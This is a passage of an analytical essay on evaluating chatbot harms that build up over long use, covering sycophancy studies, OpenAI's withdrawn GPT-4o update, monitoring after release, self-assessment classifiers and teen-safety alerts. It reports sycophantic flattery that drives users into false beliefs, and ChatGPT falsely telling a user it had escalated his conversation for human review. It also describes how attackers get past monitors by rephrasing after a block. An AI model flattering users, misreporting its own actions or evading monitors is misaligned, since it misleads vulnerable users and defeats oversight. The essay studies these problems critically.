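They also warn that a change in a user is not in itself harm. People ask for advice because they want something to change. A test that counted every change as harm would penalize an assistant for leaving a student more confident or less lonely, and would classify good teaching as harmful. Evaluators therefore have to name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. Sometimes this will require a value judgement that data cannot settle, for example if a student feels less lonely but also sees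 less of old friends.

### Repetition and dependence

Much of the case for longer tests turns on whether long use merely repeats a risk or alters it. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. The probability that a user who receives 3,000 replies gets at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and the expected number is three. This risk builds up over months, but nobody needs months of observation to find it. A developer can measure the 0.1% with single prompts and do the rest on paper. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) holds that single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms are different in kind. As a general claim that is too strong, because some long-term risk is just short-term risk many times over.

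In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the general form of this arithmetic, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate the probabilities for a small set of queries and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the individual probabilities with fewer samples. They push a model towards unsafe answers so that rare failures turn up often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

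The average rate alone may mislead. If 1% of users receive harmful replies 10% of the time and everyone else receives none, the average is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of users see any harmful replies, and each of them sees about 300 in 3,000. The complaint about the universal user is a strong one in this case, although a static test can still work if it includes the affected group's prompts. Jones and colleagues do assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they note that data from a trial release do not account for changes over time.

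Dependence breaks that assumption. The probability of getting through n replies without harm is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ),

where pₜ is now the chance that reply t is harmful given that the earlier ones were not. A static test measures only p₁. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.1% to 1% over 3,000 replies, the user should expect 16 or 17 harmful replies instead of three. If it falls steadily to zero as the assistant learns what the user needs, the figure is one or two. All of these assistants would get the same score on opening messages.

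The danger can grow even if the model's error rate stays the same. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how satisfactory answers may encourage people to rely on a system more than they should, while serious failures are too rare to correct the habit. They offer no measurements of this, but a simple calculation illustrates the risk. Suppose an assistant makes one error in every 1,000 replies, and checking an answer always exposes an error. A student who checks nine in ten answers will miss about one error in every 10,000 replies, but will miss about nine after starting to check only one in ten.

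Dependence can also do harm without a single false reply, as a mathematical model in Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, demonstrates. Their user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, which in the model they are not, and starts at 50%. In each round:

1. She states an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief.
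2. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence.
3. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence favours one side by three to two. If she starts out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, one item against them raises her confidence to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once she has seen twelve more items against vaccines than for them, her confidence is above 99%.

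Chandra and colleagues compared two chatbots that depart from impartial reporting equally often. When they do, one makes a random claim, while the other is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or false. The random claim is unrelated to the user's belief, but a user who is 60% confident in the false opinion is more likely to voice it and so more likely to hear the sycophantic chatbot support it. At every non-zero rate of departure, the sycophantic chatbot drove more simulated users to 99% confidence in the falsehood than the random one did. The effect was smaller but still present when the sycophantic chatbot could choose only among true facts, even though a fact-checker reading those replies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

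The model includes no real people, its parameters are arbitrary, and its simulated user hears only from the chatbot. It shows that such spirals are possible, but not how common they are. It also supports a reasonable defense of static tests, because an evaluator could estimate the share of sycophantic replies from single prompts by giving a chatbot the same evidence with opposite opinions attached. But no test of the chatbot alone can show how real people revise their beliefs or what they ask next.

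The late appearance of a behaviour in a conversation is weaker evidence that it depends on earlier turns than it may seem. Ibrahim and colleagues support their point about delayed behaviours with an earlier paper by the same lead author, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). It introduced AnthroBench, in which a simulated user holds five-turn conversations with a model and other models look for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claims to have feelings. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. But if a behaviour had a 20% chance of appearing at every turn, whatever happened earlier, about 70% of its first appearances would come after the first turn. The study also found that one such behaviour made others more likely in the next reply. This is better evidence, though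 the subject of the conversation could explain part of the pattern, since conversations about friendship invite more of these behaviours throughout.

### Objections and answers

The obvious objection is that following people for months is expensive, and the model may be gone before the study ends. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 twice within five months. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should be proportionate to the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task needs far less than a persistent personal adviser. They would also let developers try reversible safeguards while stronger evidence comes in. These proposals address expense better than speed. The best way to address speed is to study behaviours that many models share. If an experiment established that habitual side-taking makes people lonelier, a developer could check each new model for side-taking in an afternoon.

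Another objection is that there are no standard measures of harm to users. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, reply that psychologists already have validated questionnaires on loneliness, attachment, confidence in one's own abilities and well-being, and that newer ones cover compulsive chatbot use. They concede that a scale may not measure the same thing in a new setting, that existing methods lean towards Western populations, and that software which infers a person's state from their messages gives only a weak approximation, since users may be distressed without mentioning it. For readers and regulators, the larger gap seems to be the lack of a threshold for harm.

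 No questionnaire settles how much extra loneliness, in how many users, should stop a release.

Proving cause is harder. In principle, researchers can randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant that differ in one behaviour and attribute later differences between the groups to it. They cannot ethically assign anyone to a version they expect to cause serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues also note that such trials usually last only weeks, lose participants and may change how people behave because they know they are being watched. Logs avoid the artificial setting, but heavy users may differ from light users in many other ways. Simulated users can suggest what to study, but Li and colleagues stress that simulated dependence does not establish dependence in people.

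Ibrahim and colleagues propose to save much of the cost of experiments with people by turning validated findings into static tests. Once experiments have linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on people, evaluators can look for the pattern without repeating the experiment. They cite AnthroBench as the precedent. In that study, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first prompted to show many human-like behaviours and the second to show few. Participants rated the first version as more human-like, at 4 against 3.25 on a five-point scale. Evaluators can now run the automated part of AnthroBench on any new model without recruiting anyone.

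The AnthroBench precedent does not fully support the proposal. The benchmark is cheap and automated, but it is not static, because it simulates conversations. Its validation linked the behaviours to how human the model seemed after one session, but did not test for harm. It also compared two extreme versions of one model, so it does not show whether the smaller differences between released products matter to users. If developers trained their models to score well, the listed behaviours could disappear while users grew just as attached, so researchers would have to repeat the human part of the study periodically.

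## The case for monitoring after release

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had passed the company's checks before release, and OpenAI recognised the fault only once the public was using it.

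### What the checks before release missed

OpenAI's checks included an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares its performance with the old version's.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to launch |
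| Conversations with in-house experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some experts found it slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against a vague unease. It decided to launch and later said that was the wrong decision.

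Over the following weekend, staff watched early use and read users' feedback, and by Sunday the fault was clear. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A test could have caught this fault before release, since evaluators can measure sycophancy with single prompts. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding such tests to its launch process. But nobody had thought to require one in April 2025, and any developer may similarly have overlooked the need to test for some other fault.

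The A/B test is more awkward for supporters of monitoring, because it was a small trial of live use and it favoured the update that OpenAI later withdrew. It measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like agreement. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, so the test favoured the same tendency that training had encouraged. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Data from live use that measures only immediate satisfaction can mislead a developer as badly as a benchmark can.

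This fault was also easy to spot because within a day or two it changed the replies that many people received. A student who slowly comes to depend on an assistant does not cause such a sudden change.

### Risks that need live use

The case for monitoring is strongest for risks that no practical test before release could include, such as very rare failures. A replay of practical size would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so if each sent one message a week, that failure would occur about 50 times a week.

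Other failures take too long to show up in testing before release. To see how people behave after three months with a new model, a developer has to let them use it for three months, and Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 sooner than that. A developer could delay every release to run a three-month trial, but the volunteers would still differ from the public.

People also find new uses for a product. After the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An evaluator writing a test suite in early 2024 would have had little reason to test that use extensively.

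Psychiatric reports suggest how a test of first sessions could miss a serious problem. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other over extended use, strengthening false beliefs and deepening isolation. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) summarises a review by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues of 17 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots. In some of them, the person began with harmless practical tasks and later developed a consuming fixation. An evaluator who looked at the first week of such a case would have seen only the practical tasks. The review drew on news articles, which favour dramatic cases, so it cannot establish how common such cases are or whether the chatbot was the cause.

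### Having the model assess its own conversations

There are too many conversations for staff to read them all, so developers use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of computation when conversations are long. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation, in which Claude assesses the conversation it has just had. Anthropic has used this method since June 2026.

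1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation.
4. The system hides this exchange from the user and leaves it out of the context for later replies.
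5. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and staff review accounts with several high-priority flags in one day.

The last two steps come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), which also puts the extra computation at under 2%. Some separate classifiers need almost a quarter of a system's computing power. The model needs less because it has already processed the conversation and temporarily stored the result, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a few words.

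On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two automated assessments, so they don't reflect harm that both miss.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model is checking its own work. If an attacker has persuaded Claude that a request is innocent, Claude may repeat that judgement when it assesses the conversation. A separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's prompt has not already persuaded it. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as one layer among several, which is a reasonable answer if the other layers are independent. Monitoring also covers only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats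 with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both blocking and logging for contractors' conversations for eleven months.

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block replies as they happen. When it tested the method that way, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because an attacker who sees a block can rephrase the request until something gets through. Without a block, the attacker learns nothing about the monitor, but the model has already answered. In one investigation, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This case is a strong argument for monitoring, since a test before release can't identify a customer, but it also clearly shows the main objection, that monitoring finds harm after someone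 has encountered it.

The student with the AI companion would probably never appear in these nightly reviews. Self-assessment is meant to detect misuse, such as requests that may break Anthropic's usage policy, and a lonely student who chats every evening isn't breaking any rules.

Classifiers for unhealthy attachment are at an earlier stage. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a language model as a judge of whether a user was forming a one-sided bond with a chatbot. The judge assessed each full dialogue five times independently, and the researchers varied how many assessments had to agree to raise a flag. The judge sometimes detected a bond from the user's first message. But Claude wrote all 30 test dialogues, and real people seldom make their feelings so plain so early. The study does not show how well the judge would work on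 months of ordinary chat.

### Carrying a warning from one conversation to the next

Suppose the student writes on Monday about wanting to die, then opens a new conversation on Thursday with an ordinary-looking question about a medicine. A classifier that processes only Thursday's conversation lacks the information needed to flag it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when a serious safety concern arises. ChatGPT can then calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or direct the student towards help. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them separate from the memory feature that personalises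 replies.

OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. The gains within one conversation came from updated policies and training. The gains across conversations were measured on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with the summaries.

| Subject | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations |
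|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but the reported gains limit how high they could have been. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so a relative improvement of 50% means the earlier rate was at most 67%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, before the update the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The cases were designed to be difficult, so this is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

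Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations, and the person may not know why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes.

Safety summaries partly address the complaint that monitoring comes too late, because a warning recorded on Monday can change the model's reply on Thursday. However, all of the published gains come from internal tests, which show that the model responds better in staged conversations. Settling the matter would require evidence of what happens to real users.

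### Plotting problems by length of use

Developers can also count problems across all their traffic. *We Build Around It*, by valethrum, cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. No test before release could have produced this estimate. But developers cannot learn from a single percentage whether the people affected had been using ChatGPT for a week or a year.

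Suppose that 90% of an assistant's users are new and have some problem at a rate of 1 in 1,000, while the other 10% are long-term users with a rate of 4 in 1,000. The overall rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per 1,000.

The overall rate of 1.3 doesn't show that one group has four times the rate of the other. The overall rate can also fall while the problem gets worse. In the table below, new sign-ups halve the share of long-term users between January and July.

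| Month | Long-term share of users | Rate, new users | Rate, long-term users | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| July | 5% | 1 | 6 | 1.25 |

The rates are per 1,000 users. The problem has become 50% more common among long-term users, while the company's dashboard shows a slight improvement.

A developer can avoid this by plotting the rate against both length of use and calendar date. The two plots also help distinguish causes. If the rate jumps on one date for both beginners and long-term users, a model update is a likely explanation. If it starts to climb around users' third month, regardless of when they joined, the cause is more likely to be something about long use.

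Even then, the developer would not know whether long use had caused the problem, because people already prone to it may be the ones who keep using the system. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who stop, and collect far more personal information.

### Privacy and the harmed few

Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose a form of monitoring that does not follow individuals at all. Their framework rules out user profiles and any tracking of a person across sessions, and they treat these limits as design requirements. It relies on four aggregate signals:

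- sudden changes in the volume or frequency of output
- very similar text or structure appearing in unrelated contexts
- artificial personas that persist across many interactions
- the same content or behaviour spreading from one platform or application to another

The system would add up these signals over set periods and compare them with a baseline. Human analysts would then interpret anything unusual, decide what to do and keep a record. The framework has no automatic penalties, because a surge in output might come from a fraud operation or a school that has just adopted the product.

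The proposal is conceptual, and Skumanich and Kim say the indicators still need empirical study. They hope it would help institutions notice growing dependence on AI. Its signals seem better suited to detecting organised misuse, or a company whose departments have all begun producing the same report. One person's growing dependence seems harder to detect this way, because a student who confides in an assistant a little more each month has almost no effect on any total.

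Developers could get some of the information they need with little loss of privacy. To plot problems by length of use, a company could attach a broad label to each conversation, such as "first month" or "more than six months", without linking it to the person's other conversations. These labels would have been enough to find the fourfold difference in the example above. But the company would need to link conversations to learn how concentrated the harm is. A thousand flagged conversations might come from a thousand people who had one each, or from 20 people who had 50 each, and the second group needs help much more urgently. The company would also need linked conversations to distinguish between Mitchell and colleagues' two users, who mention depressive thoughts equally often but over very different periods.

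Linking a user's conversations creates a detailed record of their worst moments. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argues that the risk is greater than with social media, where companies mostly use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Chatbot users state it outright, and some disclose medical information or secrets they have told nobody else. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, also worries about what companies under pressure to earn money will do with this information. OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

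Companies have begun to look for ways to balance monitoring with privacy. OpenAI limits what its safety summaries contain and how long it keeps them. Anthropic has a service for business customers who do not let it retain their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service helps these customers spot misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud. These arrangements reduce the personal information that developers receive or keep. The trade-off remains, however, because any method that can find the 20 people in serious trouble must connect what each of them said on different days.

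### When the graders change

A company that monitors a system for months also has to keep its measurements comparable. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026 and scored them on matters such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, so a manager could have concluded that five months of engineering had achieved nothing.

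In fact the agent's scores had improved by 0.53 standard deviations once Zhang and Esposito allowed for who did the scoring. One reviewer had worked alone until late May. A second then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and on the same batches this reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. Zhang and Esposito write the average score of batch t as

ȳₜ = θₜ + Σ sᵣₜ γᵣ + noise

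where θₜ is the agent's quality, sᵣₜ is the share of the batch that reviewer r scored, and γᵣ is that reviewer's tendency to score high or low. A change in the second term looks just like a change in the agent. Between May 9 and August 10, the adjusted score rose by 0.48 while the new mix of reviewers pulled the average down by 0.34, so the raw score rose by only 0.13 after rounding.

A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the second reviewer was much harsher than the first about delays but flagged critical failures less than half as often (2.0% versus 5.0%). The remedy is to have both reviewers score part of every batch, then estimate the gap between them on each kind of problem before looking for a trend.

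The study covers one product and essentially two reviewers. The kinds of applicants also changed during the period, which could account for some of the improvement. If both reviewers had grown more lenient together, the adjustment would not have detected it. But the first reviewer's scores alone show a similar rise, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

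Automated judges raise the same difficulty, and Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each new version of a judge as a new reviewer. This matters especially for self-assessment, where the judge changes with every model release. In Anthropic's tests of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. If an upgrade raised the share of violations caught from 78% to 96%, the number caught would rise by 23% even if people behaved the same way. A company could mistake that for a rise in misuse. Running the old and new judges on the same sample of conversations for a while would show how much of the increase came from the judge.

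### When a warning leads to no action

Zhang and Esposito also prove that if a firm cannot change its repairs in response to what an evaluation finds, the evaluation does not change its losses from failures, and its cost is wasted. Similarly, a warning about a user in distress is useless if it reaches nobody who can respond.

In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and encouraged him to contact government agencies. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks (Adler, 2025, *Practical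 tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

This is good evidence that existing tools could have detected the problem, but it does not show that OpenAI was running them on Brooks's conversations in May, or that anyone ignored a warning.

When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he asked it to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had marked the conversation for human review. Neither was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he wrote again, he received general advice about checking the chatbot's answers. A third attempt went no better.

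User reports are the cheapest kind of monitoring, and they can include the person's own account of the harm, which no classifier has. They failed here when somebody had to read them. Adler recognises that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many of its support staff are not prepared to deal with users in crisis. He recommends staffing support teams properly, training chatbots to describe their own abilities honestly, and testing whether they do. The testing belongs before release, and an evaluator could check a model's honesty about its abilities in an afternoon by asking it to report a conversation.

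Before the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI took a weekend to notice a change that affected a very large number of users at once. Brooks was a single user, and his decline over several weeks apparently led to no intervention, though his messages and the replies were all on the company's servers.

### Testing the product from outside

Most of what the public knows about companies' monitoring comes from what the companies choose to publish. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies will be more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. Researchers can study much of social media by collecting public posts, but as Belli points out, only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

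Outsiders can still open accounts and test the product that people actually use, though they usually have to wait for the launch. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, did so with ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. Because the product is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, testing the underlying model would not have covered it. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, acknowledged at the time that the institute had not yet had the chance to test it.

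The Youth AI Safety Institute's full assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, compared ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts before and after the launch. The institute had run the first tests on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it sent more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. According to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from inside the institute, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23% after. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, though ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

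The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk. It also acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the decline. Parents have less reason to care which one caused it, since both are part of the product.

The testers also examined OpenAI's own monitoring. ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when it detects a high-risk situation. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers posed as teenagers and spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, but received no alerts. The institute received only four alerts in all its work, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It concluded that alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

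OpenAI disputes the methods, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The company told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. That delay could explain why some of the new accounts produced no alerts, but others had been linked for longer than that.

The evidence about account history is weaker than the evidence that alerts were missing. The two older accounts sent 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource, and received four alerts, about one for every 200 prompts. If the new accounts sent 240 such prompts between them, at the same rate they would receive 1.2 alerts on average, and none about 30% of the time. The older accounts may therefore have received alerts because they sent many more messages. Testers could settle the question by having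 weeks of harmless homework chat on one set of accounts and weeks of troubled chat on another, then sending the same message from both.

Even careful outside tests have limits. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the testers were not teenagers in crisis and mostly sent prepared prompts, so they measured how the product behaves rather than how it affects its users. The institute did not calculate how closely its scorers agreed with one another. It also discloses that some of its funding comes from makers of the technologies it evaluates, although it keeps editorial control.

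To study real users, outsiders need people to donate their conversations. Belli describes collecting them as difficult and time-consuming, and volunteers may differ from other users. Brooks's donation gave Adler an unusually detailed record of how one person's conversations went wrong. To learn how many other users had similar conversations, Adler would need data that only OpenAI has.

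## Does a model behave differently once it has a history with a user?

The Youth AI Safety Institute suspected that an account's history affects whether ChatGPT sends an alert. A more basic question is whether history affects the model's replies. If a model answers the student's message in month three much as it would answer the same message from a stranger, tests without history are adequate for measuring the model's behavior. The reasons to supplement them would then be that people change and that some failures are too rare to test for.

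In the notation introduced earlier, m stands for stored information about the user, h for the earlier turns, x for the new message and g for the grade. The effect of history is

Δ = E[g | s, m, h, x; θ] − E[g | s, ∅, ∅, x; θ]

where ∅ means that the evaluator leaves that input empty. If Δ is close to zero, developers can concentrate on better history-free tests before release. Those tests would remain useful even if Δ were large, provided it was similar for every model, because they would still identify the better model. People who want to test whole interactions expect Δ to be large and to vary with the model, the user and the kind of history. Monitoring has a special claim only if Δ depends on features of real use that nobody can reproduce in a test. An evaluator can often copy a history into a test, so evidence that history matters is not automatically evidence for monitoring.

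### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured this effect for sycophancy. They recruited US college students who already used chatbots regularly and asked them to put their everyday questions to a study chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The 38 people who completed the study sent an average of 90 queries over about two weeks, each in one continuous conversation. Their histories averaged 34,416 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and ranged from about 4,400 to 116,000.

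The researchers then needed questions on which an honest adviser would criticise the user. They took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote each post as a request that any student might send, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". Five models answered in four conditions:

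- with no context
- after synthetic context, which consisted of ChatGPT-written conversations on factual and writing tasks, joined together to match the length of a student's history
- after a student's real conversation
- with a memory profile, which is a summary extracted from that conversation, and an instruction to personalise the reply

GPT-4o judged whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong. If a reply did not, it counted as agreement sycophancy. This standard is lenient, since one mild criticism is enough to pass. In a check of 300 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

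| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models. Adding the 45-point rise with memory profiles would take it to about 75%, and only GPT-4.1 Mini would then be more sycophantic. This total is approximate because the rise comes from a regression that also controlled for each student's gender and politics. A developer who chose the model with the lowest sycophancy score without context would have given users with memory profiles one of the most sycophantic models. This is a serious problem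 for tests without user history, because applying the same correction to every model's score would not fix the ranking.

The synthetic context helps isolate the effect of length. A model might become more agreeable because it has learned about the student, or because any long context weakens its tendency to disagree. Synthetic conversations contain nothing about the student, so they can have only the second effect. They raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12 for real conversations, by 15 in Llama 4 Scout, compared with 25, and by 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 4. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, synthetic text had nearly the same effect as the student's own conversations of the same length. The comparison isn't perfect, because the synthetic text also differed in subject and consisted of many short conversations instead of one long one.

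Memory profiles condense a conversation but had a much larger effect in three models, so length can't explain their results. Either the personal content or the instruction to personalise must be responsible. Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction. In the two models they could check, how well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to its agreement sycophancy. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would test this more directly. Whichever explanation is right, developers can improve their pre-release tests at little expense by attaching memory profiles to a fixed set of prompts. This part of the problem doesn't require months of observation.

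The result for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, suggests that models do not necessarily become more agreeable as they accumulate history. However, a non-significant result does not rule out a small change, and GPT-5.1 was sycophantic in 41% of replies even without any context.

Jain and colleagues also studied a subtler kind of sycophancy, in which a model frames information to suit the user's views. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each proposed policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation history, and the students rated how closely each answer matched their politics on a four-point scale. History alone made no significant difference. But when the conversation had allowed the model to infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated the answers a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it had revealed nothing.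 An evaluator who used a long but politically uninformative history would have missed this effect.

### How much 38 people can show

The study collected 30 replies per model for each student's history, so it could detect a large average change but not identify which conversations cause it. If one user in 100 has a history that makes a model dangerously agreeable, a sample of 38 people has a 68% chance of including no such user.

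The participants were all students, and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the chatbot's side of every history. The researchers built memory profiles with a simple method, and commercial memory features may work differently. They compared two weeks of use with none, so the results do not show whether sycophancy was still rising at the end. Jain and colleagues expect longer use to have a stronger effect, but they did not test this.

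Llama 4 Scout's figures need particular caution because the model produced nonsense after 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded those cases. The breakdown is an effect of a long context, and a test with an empty context would not have revealed it.

### OpenAI's figures on long conversations

For someone in crisis, the main concern is whether safety training still works late in a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but break its safety rules much later in the exchange. OpenAI published no failure rates with this statement, but it had little reason to exaggerate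 a fault in its own product. The statement is therefore good evidence that the problem existed at the time.

Two months later, OpenAI published its first figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a test it had built from long conversations that models were especially likely to handle badly. In long conversations where the user asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor and its safety declined less as the conversation grew, so training can reduce this decline.

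The gains that OpenAI reported in May 2026 seem hard to reconcile with this, since they imply that the earlier success rate in long conversations about suicide and self-harm was at most two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that the tests measured different abilities, and a model can have one without the other. In the October test, the user asked for something plainly dangerous, so the model had to keep following a rule late in a long conversation. In May, the model had to connect a later request that might have looked harmless by itself with earlier messages that changed its meaning.

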